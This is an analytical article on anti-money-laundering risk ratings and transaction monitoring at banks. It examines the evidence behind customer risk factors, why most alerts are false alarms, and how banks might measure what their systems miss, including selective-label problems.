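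So the support for customer type as a risk factor comes mainly from evidence on complex ownership. None of these studies tests whether cash-intensive businesses, politically exposed persons or customers with bad press launder more than others. The Italian work also has some commercial interest behind it, since Crime&tech's *Risk Indicators* (2023) markets indicators developed from Transcrime's research.

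### Geography

Across all nine countries, companies with more links to listed countries were about a third as likely to have a sanctioned owner (odds ratio 0.35). Without the UK, they were almost five times as likely. The result reversed because British companies mostly scored low for country links but were more likely to have a sanctioned owner. On the country indicator, 93% of UK companies were in the lowest-risk class, compared with about 1% or less in each of the other countries, and roughly 1,530 of the 1,950 companies with a sanctioned owner were British.

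The version without the UK is probably the better guide. *Financial crime risk assessment* (Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi, 2024), the journal version of the study, covers 2.6 million companies in eight countries, which matches the earlier sample with the UK removed. It reports that companies with owners from high-risk jurisdictions are more likely to engage in illicit activities. But the result can still depend on which other countries are included. In the earlier data, for enforcement against owners outside the UK, the ratio for country links was 0.82, and it rose to 1.53 when the researchers also removed the Netherlands. A bank that copied the weight from one of these samples could lower a customer's score when it should raise it, or the reverse.

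The country indicator also predicted sanctions on companies better than enforcement against them. This may be partly circular, because FATF's blacklist at the time consisted of Iran and North Korea, which are also major targets of sanctions. An owner from either country could raise a company's indicator and its chance of being on a sanctions list for much the same reason. Enforcement records are less exposed to this problem, and the ratio for enforcement without the UK was lower, at 2.34.

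Some researchers and campaigners prefer to rank countries by financial secrecy. The best-known ranking comes from the Tax Justice Network, an advocacy group. But Riccardi (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Money Laundering at Country Level*, objects that nobody had tested the group's indices against evidence of laundering, apart from selected cases from leaks such as the Panama Papers. European risk rules now include secrecy anyway. The Tax Justice Network welcomes this in *Financial secrecy has entered the EU AML rulebook* (2026), arguing that secretive countries offer more opportunities to conceal illicit money. That is plausible, but a bank can't tell from the number of opportunities in a country how many of its own customers from that country use them.

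A country's reputation for secrecy can also be a poor guide to how its firms behave. In an earlier experiment, published in 2015, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tried to set up anonymous companies around the world. According to PoliSciData's *Shell Corporations*, tax havens complied with the rules more than the mostly rich countries of the OECD did. The experiment tested the firms that sell companies, not their customers, but banks base geography points partly on the quality of a country's controls.

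### Products and delivery channels

The evidence on products comes mostly from McKinsey's experience. Its consultants found that knowing a customer's products or occupation does not necessarily improve a model's predictions. They give the example of checking accounts, which count as a risk factor because people deposit cash in them. Almost every customer has one, so the factor hardly helps to tell risky customers from the rest. It is more informative to know how the customer uses the account, such as how much cash she deposits and whether the activity fits her occupation.

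If this is right, it counts against giving points for products in a static scorecard and in favour of dynamic ratings that use behaviour. But the test was again whether the factor helped to match an internal judgement of risk. McKinsey also reports that customers with several products tend to be lower risk. This may be because banks know those customers better or because they are more inclined to trust them, and the article gives no data to distinguish these explanations.

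None of these studies tests delivery channels. Findley and colleagues later emailed thousands of banks from abroad, but they used the same channel every time, so the results can't show whether remote customers are riskier than those who walk into a branch.

### The government assessments behind the weights

European banks are supposed to base their weights partly on national risk assessments, in which governments describe where laundering is most likely. Ferwerda and Reuter reviewed 11 of these assessments, published before 2020 by Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose countries with large, sophisticated financial systems, which one would expect to produce the best assessments.

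Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK relied mainly on expert opinion. That is understandable where good data are scarce, but how they handled disagreement among experts doesn't inspire much confidence. In Italy, workshop participants had to reach a consensus, which can favour the most senior or forceful person. In Canada, officials listened to the arguments and chose the opinion they preferred. The Dutch described their methods best and reported how far the experts' scores varied, but still based their conclusions on a simple average.

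Switzerland relied mainly on suspicious activity reports. The United States had an unusually valuable database of 5,000 closed laundering cases but used it only as a source of examples for the text. Ferwerda and Reuter found no government that checked the conclusions from one source against another. For instance, if retail banks file most of the reports, a careful assessor would check whether police intelligence also implicates retail banks before concluding that most laundering goes through them.

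None of the assessments defined "high risk". Canada applied the label to 16 of 27 sectors and products, and the UK to 3 of 12. The difference could mean that Canada is more exposed, or that its experts use the label more freely. A bank that operates in both countries and gives points for every "high" sector would score similar customers differently without evidence that they differ.

Suppose the compliance team from the earlier example gives customer type more weight because its government warns about cash businesses. In its own assessment, the UK acknowledged that its police knew most about cash laundering because they had spent years investigating it. Ferwerda and Reuter conclude that cash probably received too much emphasis for this reason, and believe the same was true elsewhere, although only the UK admitted it. Cash businesses may still be riskier than others, but a compliance officer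 who reads the warning as the result of an independent investigation will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

The journal version of the review, *National assessments of money laundering risks* (2024), concludes, "None showed more than minimal competence at risk assessment." Several of the eight governments have since published new assessments, which may be better. The criticism also applies more to the methods than to the conclusions, since an expert can be right for reasons she never writes down. Still, it means a bank can't treat agreement with its government's assessment as proof that its own weights are correct.

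### Do ratings at least direct scrutiny?

Defenders of risk ratings can reply that this test is too demanding. Banks use a high rating to decide where to look first, not to accuse the customer, and they can be right to look even if they find nothing. The European definition of risk also includes impact. A minister may deserve a high rating because a corrupt minister can launder enormous sums, even if very few ministers are corrupt.

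This defence is correct but incomplete. Suppose the invented bank with 1,000 customers and 10 launderers gives 100 customers a high rating. If three of the launderers are among them, 97 of the 100 high-rated customers are innocent, but an analyst who reviews one of the 100 is still three times as likely to be reviewing a launderer as one who picks a customer at random. If only one launderer is among the 100, the rating is no better than picking at random. The rating doesn't have to predict individual guilt, but the extra scrutiny is wasted unless laundering is more common in the high tier or does more damage there.

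Transcrime's model would pass this weaker test for enforcement against companies if its error rates held up in practice, because the companies it flagged would be two and a half times as likely as the average company to have an enforcement record. These studies contain no such figure for a bank's actual ratings, which include all four factor groups.

The defence also assumes that banks treat high-risk customers differently. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) tested this in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft of their study. They legally set up companies with different risk profiles and asked roughly 5,000 banks, three times each, to open a corporate account. The low-risk companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Others came from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh to signal corruption, from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles to signal tax evasion, and from Pakistan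 to signal terrorist financing. Some emails also stressed that the owner wanted to keep his identity secret. The companies' stated revenue ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

The researchers recorded whether each bank answered, refused, or asked for proof of the real owner's identity. They received 3,532 replies to 15,563 enquiries, a response rate of 22.7%. About a quarter of the banks had answered a harmless question sent beforehand, so most of the silent banks probably ignore foreign emails regardless of the risk.

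Among the banks that replied, risk made little difference. The Pakistani profile and the demand for secrecy led to more refusals, but neither led banks to check identities more carefully. The profiles associated with corruption drew somewhat fewer replies but had hardly any other effect. Revenue had no significant effect, which counts against the theory that banks knowingly accept risk for money. About 7,000 firms that set up companies and arrange accounts for clients received similar enquiries, and they were even less sensitive to risk. The researchers also surveyed 116 scholars, who had expected much larger differences.

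The draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk. The abstract of *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, which accompanies the published study, describes them more mildly as "moderately responsive", with small effects. Summarizing the same study in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude that banks "only marginally differentiated", if at all.

These findings weaken the defence less than they may seem to. The researchers counted a bank as compliant if it asked for the owner's identity documents. Every company should have to provide those, including one from New Zealand, so a bank that followed the rules perfectly at this stage would appear to ignore risk. Banks may score customers, and ask high-risk ones additional questions such as where their wealth came from, only after they apply. Still, about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify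 that they had to be the owner's, and an accurate rating is of little use if the bank checks the wrong person's passport.

A 2011 review by the UK's financial regulator gives better evidence on the later stage. It looked at how banks handled customers already considered high risk. According to Findley and colleagues, more than half the banks had not done the extra checks the rules required. Some explained that the customers were "very nice" or came "from a respectable family". The finding is old, and banks have paid very large fines since, but it shows that a bank can correctly rate a customer as high risk and still not do the extra checks.

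Another defence is that good ratings deter launderers. If they know that a bank examines high-risk customers closely, they will go elsewhere, and the bank will find few of them in its high tier because the system works. This could be true, but a bank with useless ratings would also find few launderers in its high tier, and it seldom learns about the ones it missed. Telling the two apart would require evidence such as whether launderers move to neighbouring banks when one bank tightens its ratings, and none of these studies provides it.

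Launderers can also change whatever makes them look risky, which is easier than changing banks. Findley and colleagues note that anyone can set up a shell company online within days, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. A launderer who worries that a company from Papua New Guinea will look risky can buy one from New Zealand instead. A complicated ownership structure is harder to give up if he needs it to hide behind, which may be one reason complexity was a more consistent predictor than geography in Transcrime's data.

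## Why are most alerts false alarms?

A customer's rating affects how closely the bank monitors her. Most of this monitoring uses fixed rules, and analysts dismiss most of the alerts these rules generate. In the published figures, a "false alarm" is an alert that an analyst dismissed or that didn't lead to a SAR. Neither a false alarm in this sense nor a SAR proves whether the customer committed a crime.

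### How a monitoring rule works

A typical rule combines an amount, a count, a time window and a peer group. For example, a bank might raise an alert when a business account receives at least four cash deposits of $5,000 or more within 14 days, and the total is more than twice what similar businesses usually deposit in that time.

Suppose a garden centre sells Christmas trees for cash. In early December the owner deposits $6,000 on each of five days, or $30,000 in all. Other garden shops at the bank typically deposit $8,000 each in two weeks, so her limit is $16,000 and the software raises an alert. She has done nothing wrong, but a criminal who mixes drug money into a shop's takings could make the same five deposits.

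The bank can adjust each part of the rule, but each change has a drawback. Raising the minimum number of deposits to six would clear the garden centre, but also a criminal who makes five. Comparing the deposits with those of the previous December would also clear the garden centre, unless it has only just joined the bank. The best comparison would be with other sellers of Christmas trees, but the bank may have only three as customers. Redhead (2021) notes in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* that a bank can compare customers only with others in its own data. The SWIFT Institute, which is linked to the payments network Swift, funded and published the paper. Redhead used to work on financial crime at HSBC and advises companies that sell compliance technology.

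Most banks use much the same rules. The consulting firm EY (2018) surveyed compliance leaders in late 2017, mainly about their European operations, and found that 79% used rules based on high-risk factors, such as payments to risky countries, and 53% compared customers with their peers. At least ten types of rule were each used by more than half the respondents. At a bank with several of these rules, the tree seller's busy fortnight could trigger one for large amounts of cash, another for a change in behaviour and a third for differing from her peers. About half the respondents also raised alerts separately for each account, so a customer who moves money between her two accounts may set off an alert on each.

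### What banks have measured

The best-known count comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one SAR for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the SARs, law enforcement would have followed up on about one alert in 625.

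The institute represents banks and published the survey to argue that the present system is outdated, so it has an interest in showing that much of the work is wasted. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice about the burden of filing SARs, explains that the survey's alerts concern only money laundering, while its SARs also cover fraud. The share of laundering alerts that led to a SAR could therefore be well below 4%. But several alerts can contribute to one SAR, which would make the share of useful alerts higher.

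The figure for police follow-up probably understates how much the police use SARs, because many investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. Agencies with direct access searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020).

The survey's summary gives separate figures for only one type of alert, structuring, which means splitting up cash to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded types, and 3,545 of the resulting SARs led to follow-up. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a 2018 statement to the US Senate on the banks' behalf, says the share of SARs with any follow-up is close to zero for some categories.

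The survey also covers about 2.36 million customers the banks had rated high risk. A median of roughly 6% were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3% were the subject of a police inquiry. The survey doesn't give the same figures for other customers, so we can't tell from it whether the banks rated the right people high risk.

Analysts dismiss most alerts at the first look, but the ones they escalate to a full case review are much more likely to lead to a SAR. In the institute's survey, 13 banks filed SARs on an average of 42% of such cases. GAO describes a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. It filed about one SAR for every 780 alerts, a much lower rate than at the large banks. One small bank can't represent the rest, but it shows how widely the rate can vary.

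EY's figures vary even more widely between lines of business. The table shows what happened to the average respondent's alerts, in per cent.

| Outcome of alert | Retail | Corporate | Wealth | Markets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Led to a SAR | 14.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Worth investigating, but went no further | 9.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 6.2 |
| Raised because of a data error | 1.1 | 15.0 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
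| Dismissed at first review | 75.7 | 69.0 | 84.7 | 84.6 |

Most of the survey's percentages are multiples of one-nineteenth, which suggests that it had about 19 respondents, so each column may describe only a few banks. The false discovery rate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. In the table, the rate for retail banking is 86% if every alert without a SAR counts as false, but about 77% if alerts that were worth investigating don't count as false.

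Redhead gives the widest ranges, with roughly 70–95% of alerts being false and 2–10% leading to a report. He bases the first range on publications by the consulting firms EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey, one of them published in 2010. He also interviewed 63 people in banking, technology, regulation and law enforcement. They most often put the share of false alerts at 80–90%, although two compliance professionals had seen 20–30% of alerts lead to a report.

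The claim that over 98% of alerts can be false is even less well supported. Jensen and Iosifidis took it from McKinsey's *Network analytics and the fight against money laundering*, a short 2019 article that says banks' models "often exhibit false positive rates of over 98 percent" but gives no data or source. That sentence also covers customer risk ratings, which Jensen and Iosifidis leave out. A year later, a footnote in McKinsey's *The investigator centered approach to financial crime* put the figure at more than 90% for most banks. Both can be true, but the difference matters to a bank deciding how many analysts to hire, since 98% means 50 alerts for each correct one and 90% means ten.

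The familiar "95%" has no solid source either. It is the top of Redhead's range and is close to what the Bank Policy Institute's counts imply for large American banks. In 2020, FinCEN left the cost of reviewing alerts out of its estimates because it lacked detailed data, and it used the institute's 42% for the later stage. The evidence does support the looser claim that a large majority of alerts at most banks don't lead to a report.

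### The arithmetic of rare offenders

Even a good system produces mostly false alarms when offenders are rare. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, so the base rate is 0.1%. Its system flags 80% of the launderers (the recall) and 2% of the innocent customers (the false-positive rate). It therefore flags 800 launderers and 19,980 innocent customers. Precision is 800 / 20,780, or 3.85%, so more than 96% of the flagged customers are innocent.

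Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The rule is easier to understand with odds. Before the alert, the odds that a customer launders money are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies them by *r*/*f*, here 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, which makes them 40 to 999, or about 1 to 25. The alert is strong evidence, but the customer is still probably not laundering money because the initial odds were so low.

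Higher recall would barely raise precision. A system that caught all 1,000 launderers would still have a precision of 4.8%. To reach 50%, the bank would have to cut false alerts to 800, the number of true alerts. That requires a false-positive rate of 800 / 999,000, or about 0.08%, which means flagging one innocent customer in about 1,250 instead of one in 50.

The next table shows precision at a recall of 80% for different base rates.

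| False-positive rate | Base rate 0.01% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 28.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 13.8% | 61.8% |
| 0.08% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 91.0% |

Nobody knows which column describes a real bank. The United Nations estimate of the scale of laundering doesn't resolve this, because it measures the amount of money laundered, not the number of people laundering it. The 3.85% in the example is close to the Bank Policy Institute's 4% only by coincidence. The first is the share of flagged customers who launder money, and the second is the ratio of reports to alerts.

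Rules that each rarely flag innocent customers can together give a bank a false-positive rate of 2%. If a bank runs ten rules, and each wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent customers independently of the others, together they flag almost 2%. False alarms also accumulate over time. If the whole system flags a fresh 2% of innocent customers every month, it will flag over a fifth of them within a year.

The table also shows how an accurate customer rating could raise precision. If launderers were three times as common in the high tier as among all customers, the base rate in that tier would be 0.3%, and the same system's precision there would be 10.7%.

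The arithmetic explains why monitoring needs an extremely low false-positive rate, but not why banks fail to achieve one. Referrals from bank employees are much more precise than automated alerts, with Redhead's interviewees estimating that 50–60% lead to a report. The employee has usually met the customer or seen the papers, and can rule out innocent explanations before making the referral. Part of the gap may be due to investigators trusting a colleague more than software, and employees no doubt overlook many launderers. Still, the estimate suggests that automated alerts are imprecise partly because the rules take so little into account.

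### Rules, data and penalties

Redhead thinks the main problem is that banks look for patterns of crime without knowing what those patterns are. They have no victim to alert them, as they do with fraud, no list to check, as they do with sanctions, and little feedback on their reports. The people who set the rules therefore rely on old data and professional judgement, which one specialist described to Redhead as "a shot in the dark". Criminals can also spread payments over several banks, so that each bank sees only a part that looks harmless. A rule broad enough to flag that part will also flag many innocent customers.

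Thresholds are often cruder than they need to be. A vendor's specialist told Redhead that he regularly met medium-sized banks that had kept the software's default settings, and Singapore's regulator found that many firms had no schedule for reviewing theirs. Even diligent banks can be slow to adjust their settings. Specialists in Europe and Asia said the technical work could take less than a month, but approval took another two or three. Customers' lawful habits may change during that time. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when much of ordinary life had moved online, some banks had far fewer alerts about cash and more about "unusual" digital payments.

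Poor data adds false alarms that better thresholds can't remove. In EY's survey, data errors caused 15% of alerts in corporate banking and 9% in markets, but only about 1% in retail. Large banks often keep transactions in several old systems that describe the same things differently. For instance, if one system fails to mark a transfer as a payment between two companies in the same group, the software may treat it as a large payment from an unrelated party. Eliminating data errors would raise the share of corporate banking alerts that lead to a SAR only from 6% to about 7%.

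Banks also have a financial reason to accept false alarms, because regulators punish them for missing suspicious activity but not for reporting too much. In February 2018 U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $613 million in penalties. The bank's failings included capping the number of alerts to match its staff, according to Cheung's *Cleaning up money laundering compliance aftermath*. Redhead cites an estimate that 22% of regulatory fines in the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific between 2015 and 2020 related to failures in monitoring and reporting.

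As an invented example, suppose reviewing an alert costs a bank $50 and missing a real case costs it $100,000 on average, including the small chance of a huge fine. The bank then saves money by reviewing any alert with more than a 0.05% chance (one in 2,000) of being real. If preparing a SAR costs another $1,000, it saves money by filing whenever the chance that the case is real exceeds 1%. Filing on such weak suspicion to protect the bank is called defensive reporting. It is sensible for the bank given the penalties, but it sends the police reports that are mostly of no use to them.

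Defensive reporting also distorts the measurements. If a bank lowers its alert thresholds out of caution, a smaller share of its alerts will lead to SARs. But if its analysts file SARs on cases they would once have dismissed, the share rises, and the monitoring seems to have improved even though the software raises the same alerts. So a bank where 14% of alerts lead to a SAR may have better rules than one where 6% do, or its analysts may just be more cautious about dismissing alerts.

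Banks complain that examiners make this worse. *Greg Baer Testimony* (Baer, 2017) argues that examiners can't know how the police use a bank's reports, so they grade the bank on things they can count, such as alerts and SARs. This is an industry view, and it is hard to reconcile with the FFIEC manual's emphasis on process, although a bank may still feel safer with high numbers to show its examiners.

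The American rules proposed in April and July 2026 might reduce the pressure. Regulators would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and pay less attention to isolated ones, according to Morrison Foerster, so a bank that missed one launderer would have less to fear. A bank that wants to cut its alerts substantially would be less protected, since a regulator could well call a badly chosen threshold systemic. Banks also have an incentive to raise too few alerts, because they pay the analysts. U.S. Bancorp did so and was fined, which gave other banks a reason not to.

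### Is a false alarm cheap?

One could argue that false alarms don't matter much if an analyst can clear them quickly. Doctors accept many false positives from a cheap first test for a serious disease, and an alert could serve as a similar first test. On this view, the bank should focus on how much it spends for each launderer it finds rather than on the false discovery rate.

The published costs give the reply some support. GAO estimated that the community bank with 7,000 alerts spent $4,088 on each of its nine SARs, including staff time for monitoring and investigation but not software. The total is about $36,800, or just over $5 per alert. FinCEN's figures imply a labour cost of about $29 an hour for documenting dismissed cases. At that rate, the bank's spending would pay for an average of about 11 minutes per alert, including the time spent on the 60 full investigations.

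Large banks seem to spend much more time per alert. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets and found that they spent 21.41 hours of staff time per SAR, including work on alerts and investigations that didn't lead to a SAR. If these banks still had about 25 alerts per SAR, as in the 2017 survey, they spent about 51 minutes on each alert. The true figure is probably lower, because the later survey left out fraud-only SARs, so the banks probably had more than 25 alerts for each SAR it counted.

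FinCEN estimated only 1.98 hours per SAR. Much of the gap arises because FinCEN's method, described in its 2020 notice, counts work only after an alert has become a case, while the institute also counts alerts that never became cases. Five trade groups, including the institute, objected in SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* (2024) that investigation, second reviews and approvals are part of the work of filing a SAR. The banks have an interest in a high number, but their broader definition is the right one for measuring the cost of false alarms. GAO found that about 83% of the cost of reporting suspicious activity went to monitoring and investigating alerts, and only 7% to completing and filing the SARs.

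The totals are large even if each alert takes little time or money. The 15 banks file over 550,000 SARs a year, according to the Bank Policy Institute. At 21.41 hours each, that would take nearly 12 million hours, or a year's work for about 5,900 people. This is a rough estimate because it applies the survey's average to every SAR. In the earlier survey, 19 banks spent about $2.4 billion on anti-laundering compliance, or $150 per alert. The average alert cost less than that, because the $2.4 billion also paid for work such as identity checks and currency reports.

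The 20,780 alerts at the bank with a million customers would cost about $110,000 at the community bank's rate and at most $3.1 million at the large banks' ceiling. That is roughly $140 to $3,900 for each of the 800 launderers flagged. Even $3,900 could be a good price for catching a serious criminal, so the reply is right that a precision of 4% doesn't make monitoring a waste of money.

This works only if the quick review can tell the 800 from the other 19,980. An analyst can clear the garden centre's alert in minutes if the file says that it sells Christmas trees. If the explanation is in a contract or at another bank, she has to ask for it, and the review takes longer. The time needed varies widely between cases. One bank GAO studied spent less than two hours on each report, most of them about structuring, while another spent about 80 hours on each of two suspected frauds against older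 customers.

Banks also tend to assign first reviews to their least experienced staff, often new graduates working in another country, according to Redhead. In EY's survey, 67% of investigators worked on first reviews and 22% on more detailed investigations. A former investigator told Redhead that the job was "like drinking from a fire hose" and that managers cared mainly about volume. Staff turnover is high, and people can become less alert to risk as the work becomes routine. Investigating alerts was still largely manual, according to WorkFusion's *2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey and Report* (2026), although WorkFusion is a software vendor.

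If first reviewers wrongly dismissed a quarter of the true alerts, the bank would catch 600 launderers instead of 800, and the recall of the whole process would drop from 80% to 60%. The reviewers would have little reason to notice their mistakes, because at a precision of 3.85%, only about one alert in 26 is real. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time.

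## How can a bank tell what its system misses?

A bank can review alerts that its analysts wrongly dismissed, but it has no alert file for a launderer who never triggered an alert. No bank has a list of these launderers to check its software against, so banks rely on indirect tests, each of which covers only part of what the system could be missing.

### Sampling below the threshold

In threshold sampling, also called below-threshold testing, analysts investigate a sample of cases that fell just short of an alert. If many of them lead to a SAR, the threshold is too high.

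Suppose a bank raises an alert when a small business deposits more than $40,000 in cash in a month, and 2,000 cases a year fall between $35,000 and $40,000. If analysts investigate 200 of those cases at random and file SARs on 10, or 5%, the bank can estimate that it misses about 100 reportable cases a year in that band. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 180. If the analysts had found none, there could still be up to 30.

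U.S. Bank, the subsidiary whose alert caps cost U.S. Bancorp $613 million, ran this test from 2007 to April 2012. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over one year led to a SAR. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives a range from just over 25% to 80%. Large banks typically file about one SAR for every 25 alerts, so U.S. Bank was ignoring cases that were much more likely to lead to a SAR than an ordinary alert. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead.

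It later re-examined six months of activity, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 SARs, a rate of about 9%. That is far below 50%, probably in part because the samples came from right at the threshold, where the activity was most suspicious. A bank that applied the 50% rate to everything below its thresholds would greatly overestimate what it had missed.

The test also can't reveal a missing rule. A sample of customers just below the cash threshold won't include a launderer who moves money through false invoices instead of cash.

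### Replaying past reports

In a back-test, the bank runs a new model on old transactions and counts how many previously reported customers the model flags. This is a good way to catch serious errors, such as a model that misses half the known structuring cases. But the bank reported only the customers it found suspicious, so if the new model flags a launderer whom the old rules missed, the back-test counts her as a false alarm.

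The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, also objects to requiring a new system to catch every case that was reported in the past. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, the group thinks this "No SAR/STR left behind" approach produces too many alerts. Banks would save money under a looser standard, but the objection is reasonable. If a third of the old SARs were defensive, a model that drops those is an improvement, though it is difficult to know which ones they are.

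A bank can learn more by separating its past SARs by origin. Suppose 270 began with an alert and 30 with an employee's referral or a police enquiry. The old rules caught all 270 by definition, so the bank can estimate the rules' recall only from the other 30. If the rules would have flagged 12 of those, that suggests a recall of about 40%. This estimate is rough because employees mostly notice customers who come into a branch, and the police ask about crimes they already know of.

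### Overrides and independent validation

A bank can check how often employees override its customer risk scores. If they raise the ratings of 20% of restaurants but only 1% of other businesses, the scorecard probably leaves out something they learn by visiting restaurants. The override rate doesn't show whether the employees are right. Comparing later SARs won't settle it either, because the bank monitors customers with raised ratings more closely, which can itself lead to more SARs.

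A low override rate could mean that the scores are good or that employees are too busy to question them. Employees also seldom look at low-rated customers, so a launderer with a low rating is unlikely to have it corrected.

In an independent validation, someone who neither built nor runs the system checks its design, data and results. This works best for faults that the reviewer can find without knowing who the launderers are. At TD Bank, for example, internal auditors found in 2018 that the rules for high-risk countries used an outdated list. TD also applied two rules to payments on Zelle, a mobile payment service. They flagged deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days. Personal customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so comparing the rules with that cap would have shown that these customers' payments could hardly ever trigger an alert.

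The validator needs to be independent. In 2010 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, found that the person who had validated U.S. Bank's monitoring software was also primarily responsible for it. But even an independent validator can measure recall only against the bank's own SARs.

### What US regulators expect

US regulators rewrote their advice on testing models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends comparing a model's output with real-world outcomes, including by back-testing. It also recommends having experts who are independent enough to be objective challenge the model. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, as most scorecards do, comparing its output with outcomes can also test that judgement. The guidance doesn't mention threshold sampling or override rates.

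The guidance is also voluntary. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it, and it is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It replaces a 2021 statement specifically about anti-laundering systems. The new guidance excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which may exempt many scorecards and fixed monitoring rules. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *OCC, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Adopt Principles-Based Revisions to Guidance* (2026), describes the revision as a shift toward a more flexible, principles-based approach.

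Banks still have legal reasons to test. The Bank Secrecy Act requires independent testing of the whole anti-laundering programme, and U.S. Bank's decision to stop threshold sampling was part of the case against it.

### Selective labels

Most of these tests have a problem that statisticians call selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if the judge releases him.

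The notation in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) carries over easily to a bank. Let *Y*\* be 1 if a customer launders money and 0 if she doesn't, and let *Z* be 1 if the bank investigates her and 0 if it doesn't. The recorded label is

*Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*

A launderer whom nobody investigates has *Y* = 0 × 1 = 0, the same label as an honest customer.

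Suppose 10 of a bank's 1,000 customers launder money. Four deposit large amounts of cash, which the bank's rules are designed to detect. The other six move money between companies using false invoices, which no rule covers. The rules flag 100 customers, including the four. Analysts investigate all 100 and, with unusual accuracy, report exactly those four.

The bank's data now label four customers as launderers and 996 as honest, but six of the 996 are also launderers. A model trained on these data learns that large cash deposits are a sign of laundering. It also learns that payments on invoices are not, because no customer who launders that way is labeled a launderer. When the bank tests the model on the same data, it finds all four labeled launderers, so its measured recall is 100%. Its true recall is 40%, because it misses the other six.

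The bank may even reject a better model. Suppose models A and B each flag 20 customers. Model A flags all four known launderers and none of the six unknown ones, while model B flags three of the known launderers and four of the unknown ones. Model B catches seven launderers and model A only four, but A looks better to the bank because it can count only the known ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
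| Measured recall | 100% | 75% |
| True recall | 40% | 70% |
| Measured precision | 20% | 15% |
| True precision | 20% | 35% |

Model A looks better on both measures, but its actual recall and precision are worse. The bank would discover this only if its analysts investigated the customers model B flagged, which a back-test on old labels doesn't involve.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for uneven investigation. If the bank had investigated one in ten of the customers with suspicious invoices, it could count each investigated customer ten times. But this requires every kind of customer to have some chance of investigation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases that people find easy to rule out never get a label. Fixed rules make the problem worse. They gave the invoice launderers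 no chance of investigation, so this correction can't account for them.

The bank can investigate some unflagged customers at random, so that any of them could be checked. This can uncover a laundering method nobody at the bank has thought of, but it takes a lot of work. In the example, 100 random investigations among the 900 unflagged customers would have about an even chance of finding none of the six launderers among them. At a bank with a million customers and 600 undetected launderers, analysts would have to investigate about 1,600 unflagged customers for each launderer, and they would still have to recognise the laundering.

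Researchers face the same gap. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a study of money mules (people who move criminals' money through their accounts) at one institution, the group treated as innocent includes mules whom nobody has caught. Simulations avoid this problem because their designers know which payments are criminal. In the *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) simulation, only 14.5% of criminal payments get a confirmed label, and evasive schemes get one about half as often as standard ones. These rates are deliberately low, so they aren't estimates for real banks. But they illustrate how a ranking of models can depend mostly on the crimes that are easiest to confirm.

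### Are the reported customers guilty?

The example assumed that analysts report only launderers. Real analysts sometimes report innocent customers and fail to report launderers, and the bank rarely finds out about either mistake. Defensive reports can become false labels, according to *AMLgentex* (2025), which presents a tool for simulating laundering data. A model trained on those labels then learns to flag similar customers. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, looked closely at three investigations and found that laundering labels in the same dataset differed in the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the conduct.

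GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement mostly can't correct these labels by telling banks which reports were right, because few agencies track how they use the reports. Investigators may read over 100 reports for one case and find only some useful, and their case-tracking systems don't record which ones. The law doesn't define what counts as "using" a report. Reports are also confidential, so prosecutors commonly leave them out of court filings, which leaves no easily accessible record of which ones contributed to a conviction.

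Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by requiring the Justice Department to send the Treasury annual figures, including the extent to which arrests and convictions were related to the reports, so that the Treasury could give banks better feedback. The department's first report, in January 2022, didn't include those figures. In 2024 GAO recommended a method for collecting government-wide data on the outcomes of laundering investigations. The department was working on this using a drug-crime task force's database, but the task force closed in 2025 and the recommendation remains open.

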